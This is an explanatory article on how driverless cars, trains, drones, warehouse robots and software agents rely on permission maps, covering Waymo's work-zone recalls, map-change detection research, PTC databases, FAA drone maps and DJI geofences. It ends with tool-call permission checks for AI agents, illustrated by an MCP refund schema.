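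The map of that intersection may have been accurate, but it did not include the officer, whose instructions override the mapped signals and signs for as long as the officer is in charge. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was a similar mismatch, because the lanes were open but the police were a reason not to use them. Remapping would not fix either case. When a person with authority temporarily withdraws permission, the car has to comply until that person, or someone else with authority, restores it.

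### Waymo's response

Waymo stressed that the entries on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It called the recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety and attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances. Potter reports that Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". If the three cars on US 101 belong to the count of eight, 18 of the year's 24 known entries happened on four days. The entries were isolated in that sense, but a fault shared by the whole fleet would also be expected to make several cars fail in the same way on the same day.

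The company also claims that, over the miles its cars have driven with no one behind the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Even if these figures are correct, the DMV could still be right about freeways, because the totals combine all kinds of driving and Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas. Crash counts also leave out entries into work zones that end without a collision, even if the car came close to a worker.

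Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from the 13 spring entries, and Waymo reported none from the 11 in the autumn. This is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if each entry carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 24. Entries on the same day may also have happened in similar conditions, which would make them weaker evidence than 24 independent trials.

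### What recall filings leave out

The filings contain no count of the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly. The 13 entries would mean that the cars failed half the time if they met 26 freeway work zones in the spring, but only once in a thousand if they met 13,000. Without a count of successes, nobody can tell from the filings whether the June remedy helped. The November count begins on October 1, more than three months after freeway service resumed. The cars may have made no such errors over the summer, or Waymo may have counted only from October.

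Waymo also describes the causes itself. It entered "not reported" in the cause field of the 2024 report and left that field blank in the flood recall and the June freeway recall. The explanations come from its defect descriptions and chronologies. In its letter on the flood recall, NHTSA acknowledges Waymo's report but does not claim to have verified the cause. An outside investigator with the cars' logs could find out whether the ramps in Phoenix were open in the routing data, which readers can only infer from the filings.

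A completed remedy may not fix the problem. In November NHTSA began to examine whether an earlier Waymo update had stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal.

Recalls also cover only one of the two errors a map can cause. Driving into a closed lane may lead to a defect report, but if the map wrongly shows an open ramp as closed, the car avoids the ramp and the passenger is late. Waymo then has no safety defect to report unless the car stops somewhere dangerous.

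## How can a vehicle tell that its map is wrong?

Waymo's recall filings give no error rate, but *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) shows how often roads stop matching their maps. Lambert and Hays used recordings from the fleet of Argo AI, the driverless-car company where they did the work. They divided six US cities into square tiles, 30 metres on a side, and counted the tiles where lane markings or a pedestrian crossing changed within five months.

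| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 in five months |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

The count covers only tiles that Argo's cars visited at least five times, since changes on rarely visited streets can go unnoticed.

A 10 km trip crosses about 333 tiles. If tiles changed independently, the chance of at least one change along the route within five months would be about 90% in Pittsburgh and 21% in Palo Alto. The true chances are lower, because repainting often runs for tens or hundreds of metres and changes several neighbouring tiles at once.

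Argo's cars encountered a changed tile much less often than this suggests, about once every 18,000 tile entries, or roughly every 540 km. Presumably they mostly visited those tiles before the change or after someone had corrected the map.

These rates cover only permanent changes on ordinary city streets, not freeways. Lambert and Hays say that temporary changes, such as roadworks, are far more frequent in cities. The rates also include some harmless changes. Engineers call any difference between map and road a "map deviation" (Plachetka, Maier and colleagues, *Terminology and Analysis of Map Deviations in Urban Domains*, 2020), but not every deviation is a mismatch. If a crew repaints a double yellow line as a single one, the map is out of date, but the rules for drivers may not have changed.

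### From sensor data to a flag

A car checks its map by comparing what its sensors detect with what the map predicts. It first works out its own position and heading in the map's coordinates, so that its software can calculate where each mapped object should appear. If the car is at (500, 310), facing east, and the map places a crossing at (520, 310), the crossing should be 20 m straight ahead. The software then uses the camera's lens and mounting to calculate where the crossing should appear in the image.

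This projection is sensitive to small errors. If the car's estimated heading is wrong by one degree, an object 20 m away appears 35 cm out of place, and one 50 m away appears 87 cm out of place, several times the width of a lane line.

The software also has to leave out mapped objects that the car could not have seen. Otherwise a crossing hidden behind a bus would look as if it had been removed. Lambert and Hays drop a mapped object from the comparison if the lidar's laser hits something nearer than the object. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating three-dimensional city maps, applies a similar lidar check when it marks changes in camera images.

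*Diff-Net* (2021), a traffic light detector, compares the map with the road and sorts the lights into three groups: those mapped correctly, those to delete from the map, and those to add to it. If a road crew moves a portable light, it counts twice, as a deletion at the old place and an addition at the new one.

One camera frame is weak evidence, so some systems combine many. *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps for Automated Driving* (Pauls, 2024) does this with evidence theory. Each observation divides a total weight of 1 among three outcomes: the object is still there, it has changed, or the observation is inconclusive. Suppose one clear view of a mapped traffic light gives weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If a lorry blocks the view in the next frame, all of that frame's weight goes to "inconclusive", and the earlier result does not change.

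Then the car gets a second clear view, with the same invented weights as the first. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine them, multiplies the weights of each pair of answers, one from each view, discards the contradictory pairs (0.12 in total here) and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The weight for "still there" becomes (0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18) / 0.88, or 0.82. "Changed" falls to 0.08 and "cannot tell" to 0.10. The rule treats the two views as independent, which is doubtful for two frames from the same camera a moment apart.

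Finally, the system raises a flag if the evidence for a change passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more changes but produces more false alarms. The flag also has to come early enough to be useful. Pauls takes 50 m as a comfortable braking distance in cities, and the system detects map objects up to 180 m away. It could reliably verify "significant shares" of traffic lights and signs from more than 50 m.

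### Locating the car with the map under test

The first of these steps creates a problem for all the others, because a driverless car usually finds its position using the same map it is trying to test.

Suppose the software estimates the car's position by averaging over ten mapped signs, and a crew has moved one of them 1 m down the road. The estimate will be off by 10 cm. The nine unmoved signs will appear 10 cm out of place and the moved one 90 cm, so the software can discard the moved sign and recalculate. But if the crew has moved six of the ten by the same 1 m, a method that follows the majority will fit the car's position to those six and flag the four that never moved. If the crew has moved all ten together, the software will find no sign out of place.

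In practice most landmarks stay put, and discarding the outliers works fairly well. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the car's position and looks for changes at the same time. When it ignored map elements it had classed as outdated, its average sideways error fell from 16.3 cm to 12.5 cm. Pauls tested a different method on maps that were three years old. It found the car's position less often than with a fresh map, but the positions it did find were almost as accurate. This kind of failure is fairly safe, because a car can slow down when it detects that it has no position.

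Another approach is to keep a second estimate of the car's position that does not depend on the map. Lambert and Hays describe an early method by Pannen and colleagues that ran two position filters. Both used the car's motion, but one combined it with satellite positioning and the other with lane markings and road edges from camera images. If the two estimates diverge, the map may be wrong, though a poor satellite signal could have the same effect.

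Much of the research does not address errors in the car's estimated position. Lambert and Hays assume that the position is known accurately, and *Diff-Net* takes it from the car's localisation system. Their detectors could therefore do worse where the position estimate is poor, such as on a street where the map is badly out of date.

### A benchmark of real changes

Before 2021, public driving datasets contained no real map changes, so researchers could test detectors only on artificial ones. To collect real ones, Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving, recorded over more than nine months, for places where the road no longer matched the car's map. One panel of reviewers identified possible changes, a second confirmed them, and a third described them. The dataset has 1,043 recordings, 54 seconds long on average, each with the map the car was using at the time. More than 200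 of them contain a real change.

That was too few to train on as well, so they kept the real changes for testing and trained on synthetic ones. Faking a camera image convincingly is hard, but editing a map is easy. If software deletes a crossing from the map and leaves the video alone, the pair looks just like a street where a crew has painted a new crossing. There were six kinds of edit:

- deleting a lane marking
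- changing a marking's colour
- changing a marking between dashed and solid
- adding a bicycle lane
- deleting a crossing
- inserting a crossing

Rules kept the edits plausible. Inserted crossings, for example, ran straight across the road and were more likely to be at intersections.

The detector had to decide, every few metres, whether the map still matched the road. These are results on the real changes, for lanes and crossings together:

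| Version | Changed frames correct | Unchanged frames correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera, best version | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Front camera, higher resolution | 45% | 88% | 66% |
| View from above, stitched from seven cameras | 58% | 77% | 67% |
| Front camera, map and image processed separately | 13% | 86% | 50% |

The last version did no better than guessing, which would score 50% on average. This is probably because it compressed the map and the image before comparing them, losing the information about which part of the map matched which part of the image.

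The front camera's lead over the view from above comes mostly from the scoring. The front camera's figures count only changes visible to it, while the figures for the view from above also include changes beside and behind the car. When Lambert and Hays scored the standard versions of both on every change within 20 m, each got 67%.

Synthetic changes were much easier to detect than real ones. The standard front-camera version scored 84% on synthetic changes and 72% on real ones, and the version that used a view from above scored 91% and 67%. The real changes in the test set were probably easier to detect than average, because reviewers picked unambiguous examples. Lambert and Hays concluded that the detectors were far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

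A version trained on the map alone, without sensor data, should have scored 50%, but the one that used the view from above scored 58%. Road crews often make streets more regular, for example by extending one crossing at an intersection to all four sides, so a lopsided intersection on the map is a slight sign that the map is out of date. A detector can therefore gain a few points without checking the road.

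### Naming the changed element

A warning that something nearby has changed is, by itself, of limited use to the person correcting the map. *ExelMap* (Wild, Ericson and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to mark each map element as unchanged, inserted or deleted, and to produce an updated local map. The paper tested the model on 66 real changes to crossings from the Argo dataset, made up of 20 additions and 46 removals.

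At the middle of three thresholds, the model flagged a new crossing in 79% of the frames that contained one and raised no flag in 93% of the frames that didn't. It flagged a removed crossing in only 11% of the relevant frames. Wild and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which had about nine new crossings for every removed one. Software can simulate a new crossing by erasing an existing one from the map, but simulating a removed crossing requires someone to draw one by hand in a believable place.

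Missing the removal of a crossing is safer than missing a new one. If the map still shows a crossing that is gone, the car slows down unnecessarily. If the map lacks a new crossing, the car may have permission to keep its speed where it should be ready to give way. The reverse is true for lanes, because a removed lane that remains on the map gives the car permission to drive where it shouldn't.

The model classified each frame separately. When Wild and colleagues counted a drive as flagged if any of its frames was, they caught 94% of the drives with a change. Only four drives had no change, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The strictest threshold correctly left three of those four unflagged, and the loosest flagged them all. Many false alarms came from crossings at the edge of the camera's view, which the model flagged too early and then classified correctly as the car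 came closer.

*RTMap*, a 2025 system, sorts map elements into matched, outdated and newly observed. In a test of detecting changes to crossings, it was right in 48.9% of changed cases and 66.0% of unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays's method scored 40.0% and 68.2% on the same test, well below its original scores, perhaps because the test left out changes to lanes. *RTMap*'s average of 57.4% is an improvement but only about seven points better than guessing, although Du and colleagues call its performance robust.

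Reported figures are higher for narrower tasks. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) reports 85% accuracy for changes to traffic signs on a campus, with most errors on distant signs and signs for pedestrians or cyclists. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, mentions a system that reached 95% using two kinds of lidar. Signs have standard shapes and stand upright, so they are probably easier to check than worn paint.

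Many researchers have moved from testing stored maps to building maps while the vehicle drives. They sometimes use an old map as extra input, or a satellite image, as in *ReSMap* (2026).

### Why most flags are false alarms

About a third of the frames in the released version of the Argo test set show a change, but on the road Argo's cars met a change about once in every 18,000 tile entries. This difference matters because the rarer changes are, the larger the share of flags that are false.

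Suppose 2 of 1,000 map tiles have changed, which is about what Pittsburgh's rate would produce in six weeks. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 5% of unchanged tiles. If one car drives through every tile, it will on average flag 1.8 of the changed tiles and 49.9 of the 998 unchanged ones, so about 3.5% of its 51.7 flags will be correct.

Now suppose that several cars pass and their errors are independent. The chance that a tile with n flags from n cars has really changed is

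2 × 0.9ⁿ / (2 × 0.9ⁿ + 998 × 0.05ⁿ)

| Flags in a row | Changed tiles flagged | Unchanged tiles flagged | Chance that the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.12 | 92% |

Each extra flag multiplies the odds of a real change by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. An operator that waits for three flags in a row misses more changes, because only 73% of changed tiles get them. If the operator instead waits for five cars and acts on any three flags, it catches 99% of the changes, but only 63% of the tiles it acts on have really changed.

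These invented figures are generous. The best front-camera version in *Trust, but Verify* caught 72% of changed frames and gave false alarms on 26% of unchanged ones. If it did equally well on whole tiles, it would flag about 261 of the 1,000, and only about one in 180 of those flags would be correct. A tile would need seven independent flags in a row before a change was more likely than not, and only 10% of the changed tiles would get them.

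### Repeated flags

The calculation also assumes that cars make errors independently, which is rarely realistic. Cars in one fleet use the same software, sensors and map, so if one mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a lane line, the next probably will too.

Suppose that 10 of the 998 unchanged tiles have some feature like this that causes a false alarm in every car, and that the other false alarms are random, with the overall rate still 5%. The tiles flagged by three cars would then include about 10 unchanged tiles and 1.46 changed ones. A tile with three flags would have really changed about 13% of the time instead of 92%, and sending a fourth or fifth car would hardly help.

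Wild and colleagues' results show this kind of clustering within single drives. At their strictest threshold, the model was right in 97% of frames without a new crossing. Their drives averaged about 100 frames, so if errors were independent, about 95% of such drives would have contained at least one false alarm. Only about 55% did, so the errors were concentrated in certain drives.

Misses also cluster. At the loosest threshold, the model caught a removed crossing in 12% of frames, but it caught only 47% of removed crossings over whole drives. If frames were independent, 30 of them would be enough to catch 98%. Some crossings were evidently hard to judge in almost every frame.

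Varied evidence helps more than a larger amount of the same kind. A car that passes at another time of day, from another direction or with another kind of sensor is less likely to repeat the error. A person who checks the video can also rule out the tar. Wild and colleagues assume such checks are necessary, because a system that corrected its own map without them would gradually make the map worse.

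If the operator waits for three flags before confirming a change, two cars have already driven through the changed tile and a third has reached it. That takes about 20 minutes from the first flag on a street that a car passes every ten minutes, and two months on a street with one visit a month, which is close to the minimum for Argo's count. A lane closure that lasts one night may be over before the third car comes, so confirmation by the fleet is best suited to permanent changes, and the first car to reach a temporary change has to act on its own evidence.

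### What a detector cannot find

A vehicle's sensors cannot detect some changes, such as new hours for a bus lane or the loss of a manufacturer's clearance, which is one of the non-detectable attributes that Kuhn describes. Pauls outlines a partial answer, which is to check a physical object and apply the result to the rule that depends on it. If the car verifies that a speed-limit sign is still in place, it can treat the mapped limit as verified too. This should work for rules that have their own sign or marking, but not for a rule that exists only in a database.

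Other changes become visible too late. Wild and colleagues restricted their model to 25 m in each direction. A car braking gently, at 2 m/s², can stop within 25 m only from 36 km/h or less. From 50 km/h it needs 48 m. Traffic shortens the useful distance further, and crossings partly hidden by other road users were a main cause of the model's misses. A parked van may hide a marking for the whole drive. According to the survey, a car cannot confirm a map element behind such an obstacle on a single drive, but several drives on different days may get a clear view.

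A detector is also limited to the kinds of object its designers chose. *Diff-Net* works with a predefined list and was tested on traffic lights. Lambert and Hays cover lane markings and crossings, and argue that the car's ordinary object recognition should handle cones, barriers and temporary closures. That division of work is reasonable, but object recognition can also fail, as it did when Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed lanes.

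Finally, the map may have no entry to compare with what is on the road. Waymo's map of the alley in Phoenix lacked a hard edge near the utility pole, and a detector that checked only paint and crossings would have found nothing wrong. Even a perfect change detector would have missed the traffic break on Interstate 280, because no mapped object had changed.

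## What do trains, drones and warehouse robots show?

A driverless car has to detect street changes for itself, partly because the people who close or repaint a street don't have to tell the company that mapped it. A US freight railroad, by contrast, usually owns its track, employs the crews who alter it and keeps the database that its trains use. Permission maps might therefore work best where one authority controls both the map and the area it covers. Trains, drones and indoor robots offer a partial test of this idea, because control over the area differs in each case.

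### Trains

Positive train control (PTC) is an automatic braking system that US law requires on main lines carrying passengers or certain hazardous materials, about 60,000 miles of track. It is meant to keep trains from colliding with each other, derailing because of excessive speed, entering work zones, or moving through a switch left in the wrong position.

*Positive Train Control Critical Asset Track Database Auditing System (TDAS)* (Anderson, Dasher and Brosseau, 2021) describes the version of positive train control that the largest freight railroads developed. The railroad sends each train speed limits and a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. A computer on the locomotive holds a track database with the layout of the line and the positions of equipment such as signals and switches. It locates the train on this map using satellite positioning and the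 tachometer, which measures how fast the wheels turn.

The computer regularly estimates how far the train would travel before it could stop. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer alerts the crew, and if they do not slow down enough, it applies the brakes. In simplified form, the highest safe speed at a distance d from a restriction is

v = √(v₀² + 2ad)

where v₀ is the speed allowed at the restriction and a is the train's deceleration. Plotted against distance, this gives a braking curve. A train that slows at 0.3 m/s² may travel at 24.5 m/s (88 km/h) when it is 1,000 m from the end of its authority, where v₀ is zero, but only at 17.3 m/s when it is 500 m away. Real systems also have to allow for the train's weight and the time its brakes take to build up force.

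An error in the database shifts the train's braking curve. If the database places a bend with a 10 m/s limit 200 m too far along the line, a train that follows its calculated curve will enter the real bend at 14.8 m/s. Errors in gradient also matter, because a 1% descent reduces braking deceleration by about 0.1 m/s². If the database records that descent as level, the calculated stopping distance from 24.5 m/s will be 1,000 m, but the train will need 1,500 m.

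The Federal Railroad Administration's rule *Positive Train Control Systems* (2014) sets minimum standards for testing, maintaining and modifying these systems, among other things. These performance-based standards specify a level of safety and leave railroads some choice in how to reach it.

Some railroads verify their databases by sending staff to inspect and survey the equipment along the line, which takes a lot of labour and can put track temporarily out of use. Railroads have procedures for updating the database after a change, but Anderson and colleagues warn that track can still change without anyone updating the database. Their project, which ran until February 2020, was meant to help automate the audits. In an earlier phase, the Federal Railroad Administration had found "significant gaps" between what an automated system needed and what vendors could supply.

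### What train crews reported

Hooey, Marfise and colleagues (2021), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study*, interviewed 40 railroad employees, mostly engineers (train drivers), who had confidentially reported a close call involving PTC. Thirty said that in the previous three months the system had failed at least once to enforce a restriction they knew about, and 13 of them had seen this five times or more. Eight said that on the day of the close call, the restrictions in the system did not match their paperwork, though two of these complained that the system did not show such restrictions at all. Five blamed some problems on a dispatcher's data entry or on programming behind the scenes.

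These figures are not error rates, because all 40 were volunteers who had already reported a problem, none worked for the largest freight railroads, and nobody investigated their accounts further. Thirty-five of them used a system that finds its position from transponders rather than satellites, so the results are weak evidence about the databases that Anderson and colleagues describe.

The individual accounts are still useful because they include both kinds of error. One crew member received a temporary speed restriction that the system did not yet have, possibly because the dispatcher had forgotten to enter it. The system permitted a speed that the railroad had already forbidden. In another case, a dispatcher authorised a movement but did not send the authority to the system, which could then have wrongly refused the movement. Crews also described "phantom" restrictions that appeared in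 none of their paperwork, and restrictions that belonged to the neighbouring track. In the latter case, the stored limit may have been correct, but the system applied it to a train on a different track.

Crews could notice many of these errors because they carried a second record of the restrictions on paper. But some systems do not let them compare the two records before departure, so they discover a difference only when they reach the location. People also come to rely on the automatic system. Two participants expected it to alert them to a temporary restriction, but no alert came, although their bulletins had listed a planned outage there.

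Some accidents are outside the system's scope even if all its data are correct. Three Norfolk Southern trains collided in Pennsylvania on March 2, 2024. According to the Associated Press (2024), nothing federal investigators described in their preliminary report would have triggered the automatic brakes.

### Altitude ceilings for drones

The FAA decides who may fly near US airports, and its facility maps show how high a drone may go there without special review. Each map divides the area around an airport into squares of 30 seconds of latitude by 30 seconds of longitude, about a quarter of a square mile in most of the country. Air traffic staff give each square a ceiling between 0 and 400 feet, in steps of 50, as instructed in the FAA's *Section 10. UAS Facility Maps (UASFM)*.

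If a commercial drone pilot asks to fly at or below the ceiling, the FAA approves the request without consulting the airport's controllers. A flight above the ceiling needs the controllers' agreement, so every flight needs it where the ceiling is zero. If a flight crosses squares with ceilings of 300, 200 and 50 feet, the 50-foot ceiling applies to the whole flight.

Staff set the ceilings on the assumption that all runways are in use. The ceilings are therefore safe whichever way the wind blows, but they also wrongly block flights under the approach to an idle runway. The controllers can correct these errors one request at a time.

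The FAA's *UAS Facility Maps* states that the map is for information only and that pilots must still apply for permission to fly. The staff and software that process applications use it as a permission map.

Even an approved flight can be illegal. The FAA does not check requests against certain security restrictions and leaves this to the pilot, according to its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps*. Where another rule bans drones, such as in central Washington, staff are to enter ceilings under the order as if flights were possible, because the police or the military may need to fly there. A pilot who read only the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the flight was allowed.

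The maps also take time to update. When staff change a ceiling through the FAA's web tool, the FAA's own map changes immediately, but the companies that provide automated approvals have up to 24 hours to update theirs. If a tower lowers a ceiling from 200 feet to 50 at noon, some pilots could receive automated approvals for 200 feet until noon the next day. The FAA can telephone those pilots to cancel the approvals. Its public guidance gives an update cycle of 56 days, which presumably applies to the maps that pilots download.

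### DJI's change of policy

DJI had no authority over airspace, but its geofence enforced a stored copy of rules set by others. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was working with Airmap, an airspace data company, to add temporary restrictions to that copy, such as those around stadiums during events.

DJI replaced its enforced US zones with warnings on January 13, 2025, a year after it began the same change in Britain and several EU countries. DJI (2025) reported no evidence of increased risk in those countries, but published no figures with that statement.

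DJI's main reason for no longer stopping drones from flying was the number of wrong refusals. In *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, Hollister's interview for The Verge, DJI's policy head, Adam Welsh, said that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace. A roof surveyor might have FAA approval for a fixed period and lose the job while waiting for DJI's manual review, which the company tried to finish within an hour. Wayne Baker, who works with police and fire agencies for DJI, said they sometimes ran into blocked areas daily or weekly. He knew of no documented death caused by a delay but thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

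The FAA had never required geofences, but critics worried that flights the old zones had prevented could now go ahead. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now need equipment to stop drones. Welsh replied that a geofence was never going to stop a determined offender, though he accepted that it kept some new pilots out of restricted areas.

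DJI considered keeping enforced zones around the most sensitive places but decided against it, on the principle that pilots are responsible for where they fly. This is the weakest part of its case, because few people have a legitimate reason to fly over a nuclear power plant. An enforced zone there would wrongly block few flights, and the pilots affected could arrange access in advance.

The company also argued that Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a licence plate, now helps the authorities enforce the rules. Commercial UAV News disagreed, citing the system's technical limits and saying that compliance was probably low among older drones. Remote ID also can't identify an offender until the drone is in the air.

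Hunterbrook pointed to an accident that happened under the old system, four days before the change, when a small DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The FAA had restricted flights over the fire, and DJI had put a zone there that pilots could unlock themselves, because firefighters needed to use drones too. The zone also worked only on drones that had connected to the internet to download it. Either limitation could have let the drone through, and the published accounts don't show which, if either, did. The accident is better evidence about wrong permissions in the old system than about the effects of the new policy.

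The new policy can also wrongly permit flights. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports charges against a man who allegedly flew a DJI Mavic 3 in restricted airspace in Houston on June 11, 2026, while trying to film a church. An enforced zone might have stopped the flight, but only if the drone had downloaded the restriction. Judging DJI's decision properly would require the number of illegal flights per thousand before and after it.

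### A zone that moves

On January 16, 2026, the FAA barred all drones from flying within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet above the Department of Homeland Security's sites and "mobile assets", such as vehicle convoys. No stored map could have represented this restriction, because the mobile assets move. Violators risked civil or criminal penalties, according to a court petition that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed for Robert Levine, a photojournalist.

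A circle with a radius of 3,000 feet covers about one square mile, or four squares of a facility map. If a vehicle drives towards a hovering drone at 30 mph, the edge of the vehicle's zone advances 3,000 feet in 68 seconds, so a legal flight can become illegal in about a minute.

The pilot could not look up the zone either. DroneXL (2026) reported that it covered unmarked cars and appeared on neither the FAA's map of temporary restrictions nor the usual planning apps. Publishing the cars' live positions would have solved the mapping problem, but the department would have been very unlikely to agree.

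The FAA later withdrew the restriction. Its replacement dropped the threat of penalties but added the Department of Justice to the protected agencies, according to 404 Media's *FAA Scraps Civil and Criminal Penalties for Flying Drones Near ICE Vehicles*. Levine's case continued, and in September civil liberties and photographers' groups urged the court to strike down the original restriction (Cope 2026, *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction*).

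### A correct map and a false position

Every geofence depends on the drone being able to determine its own position. Welsh described the simplest way to defeat one, which is to disable the satellite receiver or wrap it in foil so that the drone cannot locate itself on the map. A cautious designer could prevent the drone from flying without a position, but this would ground it wherever reception is poor.

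Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, is harder to deal with because the drone still has a position that looks normal. A receiver works out where it is from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of a millionth of a second in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 m, so someone who transmits imitation signals with suitable timing can make the receiver calculate a position several kilometres from its true one.

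The software then looks up P(ŝ), the actions permitted at the false position, instead of P(s). A drone beside a runway may appear to be over open farmland, where its map correctly contains no restriction. The error can also ground a drone in an empty field because it appears to be at an airport. A more accurate map would not help in either case.

An independent measurement can expose a false position, such as when a locomotive's satellite receiver reports a jump of 2 km in one second but its wheels have turned only enough for 20 m. A train must also be on a track, which rules out any reported position elsewhere. A drone can move in any direction, so fewer false positions can be ruled out, but it could check its position by comparing its camera images with a stored picture of the ground.

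### Keep-out zones indoors

Satellite signals rarely work well inside a warehouse, so a robot there usually finds its position by matching sensor readings to a stored floor plan, as a driverless car does with its map. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for robots, divides the floor into a grid called a cost map and gives each cell a number, from 0 for free space to 254 for an obstacle.

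To create a keep-out zone, the operator marks an area on an image that lines up with the floor plan. Nav2 gives fully marked cells the same cost as an obstacle, so the planner routes the robot around them. Lighter shading gives cells an intermediate cost, and the robot crosses them only if the alternatives are worse. Keep-out zones are useful for hazards that sensors may miss, such as a glass wall or a staircase going down.

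Live sensor data can raise the cost of a cell, for example when someone leaves a pallet in an aisle. By default, the data do not lower the cost of a marked cell, so the robot avoids a keep-out zone even if its sensors detect nothing there. If staff remove the hazard but leave the zone on the map, the robot will wrongly avoid the area indefinitely.

The robot can stay out of the zone only as accurately as it estimates its own position. If that estimate is off by 30 cm on a map with 5 cm cells, the robot can drive six cells into a 2 m by 3 m zone while its software places it outside.

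### Three months on one path

Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, tested how well such position estimates hold up as a map ages. They used a tracked robot with a camera and a searchlight in a small forest park in Czechia. The experiments probably date from around 2019, since the newest sources the paper cites are from that year.

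An operator drove the robot around a short closed path while it stored 32 local maps, each made of distinctive points in a camera image. On later runs, the robot compared its current view with the nearest local map, measured how far the points had shifted sideways, and steered to reduce the shift. It completed the path 178 times in three months, which produced 5,696 images. The researchers then replayed these images using different rules for updating the map, and compared the calculated shifts with ones people had marked by hand.

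| Rule for updating the map | Result |
|---|---|
| Never change it | Stable at first, but failed when day turned to night |
| Replace it with the latest view after every run | Drifted away from the original path |
| Score each point by past matches and replace the worst 5% after each run | Second best |
| Predict which points will be visible at that time, and replace the worst 5% | Best |

The poor result for the latest view surprised the researchers. Each new map contains the small steering error of the run that made it, so the errors can add up. If every run added 1 cm in the same direction, the path would be 1.78 m out after 178 runs. Replacing only 5% of the points on each run limits this, because a local map of 500 points keeps 475 of them.

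The study shows that a robot can lose its place on a mapped path when darkness changes how the path looks, even though the path itself is the same. It did not test keep-out zones, and a warehouse with steady lighting should be easier than a forest at night.

### Control of the territory

The three cases differ in who can change the world and in how quickly the change reaches the machine.

| | Trains | Drones | Warehouse robots |
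|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the territory | Usually the railroad | The FAA controls flight; others control the ground | The warehouse operator |
| Who must announce a change | Dispatchers and track crews | The FAA and its air traffic staff; pilots must check | The operator's staff |
| How soon the map changes | Authorities: when the dispatcher sends them. Database: after an edit | Ceilings: within 24 hours for automated approvals. DJI's old temporary zones: when the drone went online | When someone edits the zone |
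| Whether stopping is safe | Usually, but it takes a long distance | Only until the battery runs low | Usually, though it may block an aisle |

Control helps most when the permission itself makes an action acceptable. If a dispatcher gives a stretch of track to one train and keeps all others out, that decision protects the train from collisions there. The authority is more an instruction to the trains than a description of the track. But authorising a train to cross a broken rail does not make the rail safe, so the railroad still has to detect physical damage.

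DJI's experience supports the claim about control. The company kept its own version of rules made by others, and gave that version up after it had differed from the original too often.

The FAA's moving zone counts against the claim, at least in its simple form. The same agency made the rule and ran the official map of restrictions, but the map did not show the zone. The dispatchers who authorised or restricted a train without updating the system also worked within a single organisation. An authority that controls both the map and the territory can keep them consistent, but only if someone updates the map when permissions change.

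These sources measure errors in different ways, so they cannot show that railway maps are wrong less often than drone maps. Railways also have other advantages, such as crews with a second copy of the restrictions and trains that cannot leave the track. A warehouse would be a cleaner test because one company owns the floor, the robots and the map, but the field study took place in a park with uncontrolled daylight.

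Whether an updated map reaches machines before a change takes effect may matter more than who owns the map. A railroad can keep a rebuilt junction closed until the new database is on its locomotives. The FAA could likewise announce a lower altitude ceiling 24 hours before it takes effect, so that every company that approves drone flights has it in time. Neither method works for a wildfire or a broken rail, where the warning has to reach machines that are already moving. A dispatcher can send a new restriction to a moving train, whereas a DJI drone that had taken off without an internet connection kept the map it had.

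## How do allowlists, tool schemas and sandboxes limit a software agent?

If a user edits the permission rules of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the new rules apply from the agent's next action, according to Anthropic's documentation. The harder task is writing a rule that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, because the software that enforces it can check only some of the relevant facts.

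### The path of one tool call

A language model produces text, so it can't refund a customer or delete a file by itself. It proposes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and other software decides whether to carry it out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, describe the usual sequence. The model reads the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memory and tool descriptions, then proposes actions. Checks may stop an action before it reaches the tool. If the action is carried out, its result returns to the model, which then proposes the next action.

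Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service agent a tool called refund, which takes an order number and an amount in cents. The developer describes the tool in a schema, a machine-readable statement of its name, purpose and accepted arguments. In the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call external tools, the schema might look like this:

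```
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order":  { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "description": "in cents" }
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The shop also sets a cap of 20,000 cents, or $200, in a separate policy:

```
allow refund if 0 < amount <= 20000
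refuse every other call
```

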